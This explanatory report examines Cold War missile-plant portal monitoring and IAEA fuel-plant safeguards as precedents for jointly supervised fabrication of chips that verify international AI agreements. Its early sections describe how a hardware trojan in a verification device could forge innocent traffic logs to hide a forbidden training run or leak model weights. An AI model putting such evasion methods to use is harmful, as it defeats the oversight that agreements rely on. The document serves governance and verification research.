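# Resident inspectors at production plants as a precedent for jointly supervised chip fabrication

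## What resident inspectors are and why a chip plant might need them

A resident inspector lives at or near an industrial plant and monitors it continuously, rather than visiting occasionally as an ordinary inspector does. The host is the state or company whose plant the inspectors monitor, and the inspecting party is the state or international body that sends them. In the last years of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed resident inspectors outside each other's missile plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects plants that make nuclear fuel as part of its safeguards, the measures it uses to try to detect diversion of nuclear material from declared uses.

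Researchers who study how states could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence have taken an interest in these cases. Some want to know how many AI chips a country is making. Others have the harder goal of making chips that both sides of an agreement would trust to report whether the other side is complying. Inspectors from rival states, working in the same chip plant, might provide that trust. Checking chips at the factory gate would not be enough, because nobody can see there whether a chip has been tampered with. But a chip plant is full of secrets that its owner will not want to show a rival.

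### How resident inspection differs from other checks

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the missile arrangement worked. Teams of up to 30 monitors lived and worked next to a plant without entering it. Anything big enough to hold a banned missile could leave only through a few designated exits, where the monitors measured it, weighed it or, if necessary, X-rayed it. They also watched the perimeter to make sure nothing left another way. This method, called portal monitoring, gave the inspecting party an unbroken record of what came out of one plant.

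Short-notice inspections rely on surprise. Inspectors arrive before the host can remove evidence of a violation, and some treaties let them choose nearly any site in the country (a "challenge inspection"). These inspections are good at catching things that last, such as a secret building or a stockpile, but much worse at catching brief events. If a worker in a chip plant swaps one component of the process for an altered one on Tuesday and swaps it back on Thursday, an inspector who arrives the following week may find everything in order.

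Satellites can monitor a site without the host country's permission, and the first American–Soviet arms agreements relied on them, with no inspectors on the ground. But satellite images show only the outside of buildings. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that these images can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not what its computers are doing. They reveal even less about what happens inside a chip plant.

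Chip companies are more used to customer audits, in which a carmaker, for example, sends quality engineers to a supplier under a contract. The supplier wants the order, the carmaker can buy elsewhere, and the engineers are mostly looking for carelessness. Resident inspectors have to allow for the possibility that the host is cheating on purpose, with its government's help.

A resident inspector cannot see a second plant that the host has kept secret. Baker recounts that an earlier version of the IAEA's nuclear inspection system, built around declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Secret plants are a smaller worry for AI chips at present. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that a secret plant for the most advanced AI chips would be too large and complex to be feasible today, but they expect this to change if dangerous AI work comes to need less computing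 power.

### What a chip plant does

A fab is a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers, often to another company's design. CST, the British government's Council for Science and Technology, compares the designer to an architect and the manufacturer to a building firm. It says that designing a leading-edge chip costs $50–100 million and building a fab costs about $20 billion.

The fab receives the chip's design as a file, essentially a large database of polygons that gives the shapes on every layer. The fab often adjusts this file to suit its own machines. Mask makers then turn the layers into patterned plates called masks. Light shines through each mask to print a layer of the design on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines build up the chips layer by layer, printing patterns, etching material away and depositing more, until the wafer carries a grid of near-identical chips. Each chip's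 area on the wafer is called a die. Averroes' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from a vendor of inspection tools, gives a figure of over 1,000 process steps for an advanced logic chip.

Next, fine probes test each die for faults. A saw cuts the wafer apart, and a packaging plant, often at another site, mounts the good dies in housings with electrical contacts. The packaged chips go through a final test before shipment.

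The fab's tool settings, materials, order of steps and yield (the share of dies that work) are process secrets. Competitors would learn a great deal from them.

### A chip that two rivals would both have to trust

Suppose the United States and China agree to release powerful AI models only after certain safety tests, or to limit the size of training runs. Each would want evidence that the other was complying, and much of that evidence is inside data centres. One way to get it is with a verification chip, which checks or reports compliance, so every party must trust it.

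*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses one example, a device that sits between the servers in an AI data centre and logs a random sample of the data they exchange. The data centre's owner, who is the host here as a plant's owner would be, declares what the servers were doing, such as answering customers' questions with an approved model. Software on secured computers then compares the logs with the traffic that this work should have produced. A large secret training run should produce traffic that does not match the declared work.

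*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes devices placed on the wires that lead out of an AI cluster. Each device computes a hash of the outgoing data, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but lets an auditor later confirm that the host has handed over the original.

Suppose the chip inside the logging device contains a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change that makes it leak, fail or report falsely under some condition. If the host's own country made the chip, the inspecting party has to worry about false reports. Before starting a forbidden training run, the host might send the chip a particular string of bytes that makes it log innocent-looking traffic instead of the real traffic. Switching the device off would not work because, as Cankaya observes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute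 Verification*, the inspecting party would notice the missing records. The host would therefore need hardware that forges plausible ones.

If the inspecting party's country made the chip, the host has to worry. The device sits on wires that may carry customers' data, program code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a rival would very much want). A trojan in the chip could leak this information a little at a time, for instance through tiny variations in the timing of ordinary signals, or sabotage the data centre in a crisis.

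These two fears call for different levels of assurance. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reckon that a state would have to compromise a large number of devices to get around rules on AI development. A single compromised device may be enough for espionage. Harack and colleagues describe a case in which one altered piece of hardware, once inside a protected group of AI chips, exposes large amounts of sensitive data. So the host arguably needs the stricter guarantee. If the agreement is reciprocal, each state hosts inspectors in its own data centres and inspects the other's, so each has both fears about the same model of chip.

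Letting each country make its own chips does not solve this problem. Under Cankaya's rule, a state should never trust a chip that it did not fabricate and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. A chip from an American fab would then satisfy the United States but not China, and a chip from a Chinese fab would satisfy only China.

A hardware specialist whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, since such a change leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of approval. These checks would make it harder for a lone saboteur to hide a trojan. They offer less protection in the situation Baker and colleagues have in mind, where the designer, the manufacturer and the data centre's owner may all be working together under a government's direction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)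 also treats tampering in the supply chain as the more serious threat from states, because a change made during design, fabrication or packaging can spread through an entire production run.

Inspectors might need to watch chips being made because finished chips are hard to check. For the most advanced chips, Harack and colleagues know of no method that can image tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying the chip. A state can take some chips apart, but this makes them useless and does not prove that the remaining chips are the same. A logging device does not need the performance of a leading AI chip, so the supervised plant could be older and simpler. It might still have to make millions of devices, because Baker and colleagues estimate that the most precise version of the scheme might require one for every AI chip in a data centre.

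### Counting, checking designs and certifying

Inspectors in a fab could be trying to establish any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A chip plant might need resident inspectors to check how many chips it made and whether all of them went where the host said they would. An agreement that caps chip production depends on this information, as does one that requires every AI chip to sit in a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found some form of production tracking in six, fab inspections in three and production caps in two. These measures address the problem of chips with no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of these among the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that the research group Epoch AI counted worldwide.

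Or they might want to confirm that the plant makes only permitted designs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that forbids research into better AI chips, and proposes monitoring the few companies that make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking a finished sample apart. This takes more access than counting chips does, though the plant can still keep much from the inspectors. A chip that exceeds a performance limit by enough to matter presumably differs from a legal one in fairly obvious ways.

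Certifying that a chip contains nothing hidden is a separate and harder task. A trojan might occupy a tiny part of a chip that is properly recorded, carries the approved design's name and runs at the approved speed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) partly separates the aims of inspection. It groups limits on chip numbers and checks for authorised designs under fab inspections, and separately lists verifying that new chips have their governance features built to specification. Even that verification is easier than certification, because an inspector can show that a feature is present by finding it. Certifying that there are no other features requires ruling out every place where one could be, and a trojan that waits for a secret trigger may pass every ordinary test.

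The missile inspectors served the second aim. Their main job was to confirm that no missile of a banned type left the plant, and they could do much of this by checking size. IAEA inspectors in fuel plants serve the first aim by checking that the nuclear material on site matches the host's declared accounts. Uranium and plutonium also emit radiation, which, as Baker notes, makes them unusually easy to track, while a trojan has no comparable signature.

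Neither precedent served the third aim, because the United States never planned to rely on Soviet missiles for its own use. The closest parallel to the verification chip in these arrangements may be the inspectors' equipment. Under some of the treaties that Baker reviews, hosts examined the instruments that inspectors brought and supplied some of the instruments themselves, while inspectors used calibration standards to check for sabotage. Both sides would have similar suspicions about a verification chip, but tape measures, scales and radiation detectors are much easier to check.

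*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* draws an analogy with the IAEA because an attack on a chip need not be impossible as long as it leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. This seems right for a chip that someone opens and alters after it has left the factory. The argument is weaker for a trojan that was there from the start, because inspectors have no earlier, clean version of that particular chip to compare it with.

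Several groups have therefore proposed overseeing manufacture itself. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each major bloc present in the plants that make verification chips. Baker and colleagues list oversight of manufacturing as something that could supplement or replace the dissection of sample chips, and Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals produce verification hardware cooperatively, perhaps in older-generation fabs. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the available techniques and found none sufficient alone. They recommend layering several and concentrating on the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Cankaya instead tries to design a system that doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. He considers proving that an advanced chip is free of such tampering an unsolved problem, and he wants a system that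 states could deploy within weeks or months.

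## Missile inspectors at the plant gate in Votkinsk and Magna

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to make no more. The production ban was hard to check because the Soviet Union planned to keep building a permitted missile at a plant that had built a banned one.

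As a narrow exception, the treaty allowed a ballistic missile outside its limits to have one stage (a section with its own rocket motor) that looked like a stage of a banned missile (Reagan Library, 1987). The two stages could not be interchangeable, and the permitted missile could have no other such stage. Paragraph 6 of Article XI gave each state the right to station resident inspectors at one of the other's plants.

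Under the INF Treaty, teams of up to 30 inspectors could watch the plants around the clock for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history of the treaty's inspections. The Americans monitored the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. Workers there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a similar-looking intercontinental missile that was allowed. The United States made no permitted missile that looked like a banned one, so the Soviet inspectors monitored a former production plant, Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until June 1987.

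### The rules at the gate

Section IX of the treaty's inspection protocol governed what the resident inspectors could do. Anything large and heavy enough to be a banned ballistic missile, or the longest stage of one, had to leave through a single exit, the portal. The plant could have no more than two other exits, and the inspecting party could put sensors on them. Aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency.

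Before a large shipment reached the portal, the host had to declare whether it contained a missile. A vehicle too small or too light to hold a banned missile could drive on. If it was big enough but the host had declared no missile, the inspectors looked inside. If they found a crate or covered object that could hide a missile, the host had to show them that it didn't.

Inspectors checked declared missiles more closely. Each missile travelled in a launch canister, a closed tube that they could measure and X-ray. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and measure the missile's stages inside it while the host's escorts watched.

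The two governments settled the finer details in December 1989 in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, available online from the Federation of American Scientists. The host had to give at least 30 minutes' notice of a large vehicle. At Magna, a vehicle originally counted as large if its cargo was at least 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. The memorandum cut the length to 3.25 metres, which brought more cargo under inspection. At Votkinsk, where whole missiles left by rail, the threshold was a railcar or a lorry's cargo section 14 metres long.

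The protocol also allowed inspectors to weigh vehicles, but the two sides agreed that inspectors would instead look inside every vehicle over the size limit. Either government could end this arrangement with six months' notice. Looking inside was cheaper than installing scales, though it gave the inspectors a little more access.

Some traffic faced lighter checks for practical reasons. Vehicles could enter the Magna plant unimpeded, since the treaty restricted only what came out. Lorries carrying nitroglycerin and other explosives could leave without stopping, after the Soviets had measured each type of lorry once. Both exemptions make sense when the forbidden object is several metres long, but they would be harder to defend at a plant where the contraband could fit in a pocket.

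At first, the Soviet inspectors at Magna patrolled the fence at random times. The 1989 memorandum required inspectors to tell the host before each patrol, and limited them to checking that the fence was intact and that nothing had crossed it. Advance notice made the patrols less of a surprise, but it is hard to lift a missile over a fence between the notice and the patrol.

### Two plants and two teams

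The Magna site covered 185 acres. Before the inspectors came, the Hercules Corporation and the American government's new On-Site Inspection Agency put up a double chain-link fence around it, nine feet high and two miles long, and built a portal road for large vehicles. According to the official history, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left in an average week. The plant was still producing rocket motors. It belonged to a private company, and in that respect it is a closer parallel to a chip plant than Votkinsk was. The agency trained every employee and senior manager in security and the treaty's rules. The agency's director, General Lajoie, praised the company for its cooperation after what the history calls "a difficult start".

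Colonel Anatoly Samarin's team of 22 arrived in Utah on 2 July 1988 but waited until 5 July to begin, out of respect for the American holiday. The inspectors worked 24-hour shifts, one every three days, and at first had little equipment beyond a measuring tape and a fixed rod. American escorts stayed with them on the site and confirmed their measurements.

At Votkinsk the Americans had a compound of about two and a half acres, 50 yards from the plant's main exit, with a road and a railway line past it. The plant's perimeter was 4.7 kilometres long. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes round-the-clock shifts of one duty officer and three inspectors, who always worked in pairs under American policy. Soviet escorts and interpreters were present whenever they measured something.

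Most of the Americans at Votkinsk were contractors. The Hughes Technical Services Company won a $1.8 million contract in June 1988 to run and maintain the monitoring equipment, and supplied up to 23 of the 30 inspectors. They included electronics technicians, Russian linguists, civil engineers, physician assistants and chefs. Military officers and treaty specialists from the On-Site Inspection Agency led the team and dealt with Soviet officials. The agency wanted to keep its own staff small, and much of the work was keeping machines running at a site where winter temperatures could fall to −38°F.

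Life was confined for the inspectors at Votkinsk. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the team in February 1991, wrote in a letter reprinted in the official history that everyone also took 12-hour shifts watching traffic from a small metal building. They had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, and the Soviets often refused. The protocol let resident inspectors travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, with permission and only for leisure. These limits kept them from wandering around a closed city and from doing much spying.

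### Finding twenty centimetres inside a railcar

Inspectors at Magna could apply a simple test, because the plant was not supposed to make anything that resembled a Pershing II first stage. At Votkinsk missiles left the plant legally, so the American inspectors had to work out which kind each one was.

The two-stage SS-20 and the three-stage SS-25 had first stages that looked alike, and their canisters and railcars were similar in size and weight. The clearest measurable difference was in the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. The Americans worried that the Soviets might put an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. To rule that out, they had to detect this 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister in a closed railcar.

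They planned to do it with CargoScan, a very large X-ray machine. A cable would pull the railcar past a narrow vertical beam at 15 to 18 centimetres a second, and sensors on the far side would build up an image strip by strip. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres along the railcar, so the missing 20 centimetres would be easy to see.

The same image could have shown much more about the Soviet Union's newest mobile missile, so the 1989 memorandum restricted what the Americans could image. They could image only the second stage, with a margin of 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other, and had to leave out a band 139 centimetres wide along the middle of the missile. The two remaining strips, along the top and bottom edges, were enough to find where the stage began and ended. The Soviets presumably cared most about the excluded band, where the beam would have passed through the centre of the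 motor.

To enforce these limits, the Soviets could shield the parts of the missile that were off limits, and they marked the railcar to show where the beam should be turned on and off. Before each scan they attached small radiation detectors to the outside of the railcar, and afterwards both sides read them. If the image extended outside the agreed zone, the Americans had to erase it while the Soviets watched, and then scan again. An information barrier restricts what inspectors see even further, by showing them only an agreed result.

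Under the memorandum, if CargoScan failed and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan, unless the Soviets had caused the fault or it was beyond anyone's control. The rule protected the plant's deliveries and gave the Americans a strong reason to maintain the machine. A host that could break the machine without getting caught would also have benefited, which may be one reason the protocol forbade the host to interfere with the equipment.

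American inspectors could use the eight canister openings as a random check in place of X-rays. They could pick any missile that came through the gate, so the Soviets could never be sure that a disguised SS-20 would get past. That made cheating risky, but most missiles would still leave unopened.

### The CargoScan dispute of March 1990

CargoScan was behind schedule when the first year of monitoring ended in June 1989. The Soviets still had to approve its technical documents and finish its buildings, and the Americans still had to ship and test much of it. The X-ray source was not installed until January 1990, after the two governments had signed the memorandum. In Washington, opponents of the treaty such as Senator Jesse Helms cited the delay as proof that nobody could verify compliance with the treaty.

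In February the Americans declared the machine ready. Late in the month Soviet officials raised objections about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered each one, citing the treaty and the memorandum, but did not persuade them. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, later wrote in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, published in The Moscow Times, that the Soviets worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel and which design details they might reveal.

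On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured the canister, and Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviets refused to move the railcar to the scanner. Neither side wanted to force the matter, so they agreed to park the railcar in an inspection building inside the American compound while their governments talked.

It stayed there for eight days. Soviet guards and American inspectors watched it together, and Lifflander recalls that the guards put their rifles on the floor while the inspectors threw a football around. The plant's managers worried about the fines that their customer, the Soviet defence ministry, charged for late delivery. They told the Americans, half joking, that the fines had reached $27,000 and that a contribution would be welcome.

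On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that the railcar was leaving and that others would follow without scans. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister. They removed the lid. The inspectors shone their torches along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. The railcar then left. Two more missile railcars left later that day after a manual inspection, also without a scan.

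Secretary of State James Baker protested to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk, who spent five days going through CargoScan's procedures with its operators. According to the official history, they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do everything the memorandum allowed. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles. Washington classed the episode as an "ambiguity", not a violation.

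Ten weeks before the dispute began, the two sides had signed a detailed agreement about this X-ray machine, down to the length of each pulse. The Soviets still balked when the Americans were about to use it on a Soviet missile. A chip company might well do the same when faced with a new instrument.

Opening the canister let both sides settle the first railcar, because the Americans could confirm its contents without using the disputed machine. Openings could not have replaced CargoScan for long, since three missile railcars came up for inspection in nine days and the Americans could demand only eight openings a year. The manual checks on the two later railcars gave weaker evidence than an X-ray would have, because the SS-20 and SS-25 canisters were so similar.

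### Whose equipment could anyone trust?

CargoScan was the largest of many American devices at the gate of a secret Soviet factory, and the Soviets had their own equipment at Magna. Any of these devices might have done more than it was supposed to, so the treaty also treated the inspectors' equipment as a possible security risk.

Under the protocol, the host examined equipment every time it entered the country, with the inspectors present. Both sides had to be satisfied that it could do nothing unconnected with the inspection. If it could, the host impounded it until the team left. Approved equipment went into tamper-proof containers in a secure store at the point of entry, and under a "dual-key" system nobody could reach it unless both sides were present. The memorandum specified that the inspecting party would own the containers' locks and seals.

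For large shipments to the monitoring stations, the inspecting party sent an inventory at least ten days ahead. If the host examined the cargo at the airport, both sides then sealed it and checked the seals together when it reached the plant. The inspecting party also had to hand over its installation drawings and operating manuals. Inspectors on patrol could use their own radios only if the radios had no parts that would let them work on frequencies other than the agreed one, and the host could check the radios at any time.

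The most elaborate procedure was for neutron detectors, which the Americans wanted for short-notice inspections at missile bases, where they also had to tell SS-25s from SS-20s. The Americans had to bring three detectors. The Soviets chose one, bought it and had 30 days to study it before deciding whether to allow detectors of that kind. They could then partly dismantle the other two, without damaging them, while the Americans watched, and the Americans could test them afterwards for sabotage. The Americans could not have prepared an unaltered detector for study and kept altered ones for use, because the Soviets chose which one to study. Checking verification chips by sample raises the same problem, but it is harder to solve.

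One inspector and one escort signed for each measurement on the spot. Escorts took any photographs with the inspecting party's instant camera, and each side kept a print. Within three days of the end of each month, the inspection team leader had to deliver a report in English and Russian, to which the host could add comments. Both sides signed it and each kept a copy. Neither side could later claim that the other had invented a reading, although the signatures did little to guard against an instrument that gave false readings.

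Each side proposed up to 200 of its own citizens as resident inspectors, and the other had 20 days to strike out anyone it found unacceptable. The later START treaty on long-range weapons kept this broad veto for resident monitors but allowed objections to short-notice inspectors only on narrower grounds, such as a criminal conviction or an earlier expulsion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The difference seems reasonable, since someone who lives beside a missile plant for months has more time to learn things than someone who visits for a day.

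### Reciprocity and the Special Verification Commission

Almost every right that one side had at Votkinsk, the other had at Magna. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes this reciprocity as a complication for the planners, because anything they did at one plant affected the other. It also encouraged restraint, since a host that made life hard for the inspectors could expect its own inspectors to suffer for it. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Samarin's team, and the American commanders would fly to Utah on their trips home to see for themselves.

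Each host built permanent homes for the inspectors, and the inspecting party paid. The Soviets chose a site in West Jordan, a suburb near Magna, where the Americans built a $1.6 million complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. At Votkinsk, Soviet engineers built three dormitories and an office building beside the plant, and later a sauna. The Soviet inspectors moved into the West Jordan complex on 18 April 1989, about two weeks after the Americans moved into their housing at Votkinsk.

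The two sides had equal rights on paper but did not have to use identical checks. Each ended up with a method that suited the plant it was watching. The Soviets chose not to put an X-ray machine at Magna. Instead, the Americans agreed to let them see and measure every missile stage leaving the plant that was over the size limit. The Soviets could change their minds with nine months' notice.

The two arrangements could also end together. If, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 consecutive months without assembling any ballistic missile that resembled a banned one, both sides would lose the right to portal monitoring until such assembly resumed. A jointly supervised chip plant would have no counterpart unless the parties built two, so the host would have less to lose by obstructing the inspectors.

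The two team leaders handled small problems at the plants, where they met regularly, at Magna every week. Larger problems went to the two governments and then to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva, which had one delegation from each state. Its job was to settle questions about compliance and improve how the treaty worked. Delegates took turns presiding and talked in confidence, but their agreements were public unless both sides decided otherwise, according to the official history.

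The Commission began work in June 1988, before the first inspectors reached the plants. It provisionally applied draft procedures, then spent about 18 months turning them into the memorandum of December 1989. The treaty allowed the two states to improve its inspection rules without formally amending it, so experience at the gates could change the rules fairly quickly, as it did with the size limit at Magna. However, the Commission could solve a problem only when both governments wanted it solved, because neither side could outvote the other.

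### From START to the end of inspections

Resident inspection at Votkinsk continued after the INF Treaty inspection regime that created it had ended. The treaty's inspection rights ran for 13 years, and all inspection and monitoring under it ceased on 1 June 2001, although the bans on missiles remained in force, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The short-notice inspections that ended then had already been reduced by design, from 20 a year in the first three years to 15 and then 10, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

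By then START had given the Americans a second reason to be at Votkinsk. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty in 1991 to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons, and it provided for continuous monitoring of the perimeter and portals of certain missile plants. Each state could keep up to 300 people on its list of monitors. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* confirms that START extended the American mission. The purpose of the mission had shifted, because START limited the SS-25 and its successors themselves.

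The Americans left when START expired in December 2009, after more than 21 years at the gate. New START, which replaced it, allowed short-notice inspections of nuclear bases but had no resident inspectors at missile plants. Scott Ritter, one of the first inspectors at Votkinsk, recounts in *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right* (2022) that Russia later suspended all inspections under New START. They never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving none of the on-site inspection rights from this line of treaties in force.

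### What the gate could not show

The INF Treaty collapsed in a dispute over a missile that inspectors at the Votkinsk gate could not have caught. The United States accused Russia of developing and deploying the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that could fly further than 500 kilometres. Russia denied it. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

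The INF inspectors had lost their rights 18 years earlier, but they probably would not have helped even if they had kept them. Each side could watch only one of the other's plants, so the inspectors would have missed a missile built anywhere else. The special checks on large shipments in Section IX applied only to ballistic missiles. A cruise missile, which flies more like a small aircraft, is much shorter than 14 metres, so it could have gone past the Americans at Votkinsk in an ordinary lorry that they had no right to open.

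Even if the inspectors had opened the lorry, they would have struggled to tell whether the missile was legal, because the limit depended on how far it could fly. For a new type of cruise missile, the treaty defined range as the distance it would cover in its standard design before running out of fuel. Inspectors could not work this out by measuring the outside of the missile or X-raying its edges. Legality also depended on the intended launcher, since the treaty covered cruise missiles launched from the ground but not those launched from ships or aircraft. Under certain conditions, both states could even test the exempt kinds from a fixed launcher on land. Two similar missiles might therefore differ in legal status because of their fuel, launchers or test history.

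Portal monitoring worked at Votkinsk because the SS-20 and the SS-25 differed in a length that the Soviets could safely reveal. The inspectors never needed to know how the SS-25 worked or how the plant made it. No such outside measurement would reveal a hardware trojan in a chip, so inspectors looking for one would have to enter the plant, as IAEA inspectors do at plants that make nuclear fuel.

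## IAEA safeguards inside nuclear fuel fabrication plants

Inspectors can recognise a missile by its shape when it leaves the plant, but nuclear material changes form as it moves through a fuel plant. It usually arrives as powder. Machines press the powder into pellets, seal the pellets in metal rods and bundle the rods into assemblies for a reactor. Some of the material sticks to the equipment or ends up as scrap. The IAEA would learn very little by watching the exits, so its inspectors go inside and check the plant's records of its nuclear material.

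*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces the method to a commercial practice at West Valley in New York State, where the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969. Reprocessing plants recover plutonium and uranium from used fuel. The power companies that owned the fuel wanted to know how much they were getting back, so they sent agents to watch the measurements and sometimes to test samples themselves. The IAEA modelled its inspections on the agents' work. At first its inspectors mostly watched the operator's staff take readings and recorded them.

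### Following material through a plant

The host declares how much nuclear material it has and where it is, and the inspectors check the declaration. To make this manageable, the host and the IAEA divide the plant into material balance areas, each with boundaries where the operator can measure everything that goes in or out. The operator records each batch at "key measurement points" on the boundaries and in the stores, and the inspectors check a selection of the batches. They can measure the radiation from a closed container, which is quick and doesn't disturb the contents, or take a small sample for chemical analysis, which is slower but usually more accurate.

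Seals and cameras reduce the need for inspectors to measure the same containers repeatedly. Once inspectors have measured a container, they can seal it or leave it in a store under camera surveillance. If the seal is intact on the next visit and the images show no movement, they can still rely on the earlier measurement.

These accounts would miss any material that bypassed the measurement points, so inspectors also compare the building with its drawings, ideally before it becomes radioactive. At the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan, they traced the most important pipes before workers permanently closed the shielded rooms. Tests there also exposed a design fault in the tank where the plant makes its first accurate measurement of dissolved fuel. Sheaths around the measuring tubes trapped air and distorted the pressure readings, and the operator had to cut them away at great cost.

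At regular intervals, the operator closes the books on each area and works out the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing was lost, but it almost never is. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the IAEA found that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so the results left out any plutonium in undissolved specks of fuel. The specks passed into the next balance area and then into the waste, and probably distorted the accounts of both areas.

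### How measurement error can hide a bomb's worth of plutonium

The IAEA compares any gap between a plant's recorded and measured nuclear material with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make a nuclear weapon, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. A plant that handles tonnes of plutonium can show a gap this large even when nobody has taken any.

A hypothetical fuel plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium and receives another 2,000 kilograms, about as much as Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (2026) plans to process at its new fuel plant in 2030. The plant ships 1,900 kilograms and finds 388 kilograms in stock at the end of the year. The material unaccounted for is 300 + 2,000 − 1,900 − 388 = 12 kilograms, or one and a half significant quantities.

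Suppose that the combined measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent of the year's receipts, or 10 kilograms. An honest plant would then show a gap of 12 kilograms or more about one year in nine. If the IAEA wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has to set its threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 16.5 kilograms. A host that stole 8 kilograms would cross this threshold only about one time in five. The theft would have to be about 33 kilograms, twice the threshold, for the IAEA to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

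Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the general formula for the smallest detectable loss, which is 3.29 times the relative measurement error times the throughput between inventories. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this formula to the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant, then still being planned. With a 1 per cent measurement error and one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. In 2001 the IAEA still expected a 1 per cent error at reprocessing plants.

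Closing the books more often helps because less material passes through in between. In the example above, a month's receipts come to about 167 kilograms, and a 0.5 per cent error on that is less than a kilogram. A sudden loss of 8 kilograms would be harder to detect than this figure suggests, because the figure leaves out the error in measuring the stock, which does not shrink when the period gets shorter. A host could also take a little each month instead of 8 kilograms at once.

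Operators also cannot keep stopping production for a full inventory, which takes about a week at a large plant. Near-real-time accounting instead uses instruments and operating records to estimate how much material is still in the process while the plant runs. This method has also had failures. In 2005 the operator of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, discovered that a pipe had leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Lyman recounts that the operator's accounting staff first noticed a problem about eight months after the leak began, although the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accounting at Thorp as fully operational four years earlier. The accounting staff still detected the problem sooner than the safety instruments, several of which were broken.

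Wafers and dies can be counted individually, so a fab's accounts would avoid most of this error, though the fab would still have to explain its scrap.

### Uranium plants and plutonium plants

The IAEA does not keep inspectors permanently in every fuel plant. Most fuel plants make low-enriched uranium fuel for ordinary power reactors. This uranium contains too little of the isotope uranium-235 for a bomb, so a host country that diverted some would still have to enrich it further. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity, which is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form, within a year. For plutonium already separated from used fuel at a reprocessing plant, it aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within a month.

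Inspectors therefore visit low-enriched uranium plants periodically to check the stock. In Japan, they also turn up on random dates at short notice. Operators regularly file data in an electronic "mailbox", according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019). An operator who has already declared what is in the plant cannot adjust the figures after hearing that inspectors are on their way. (Enrichment plants have their own system of unannounced access, designed around their secrets.)

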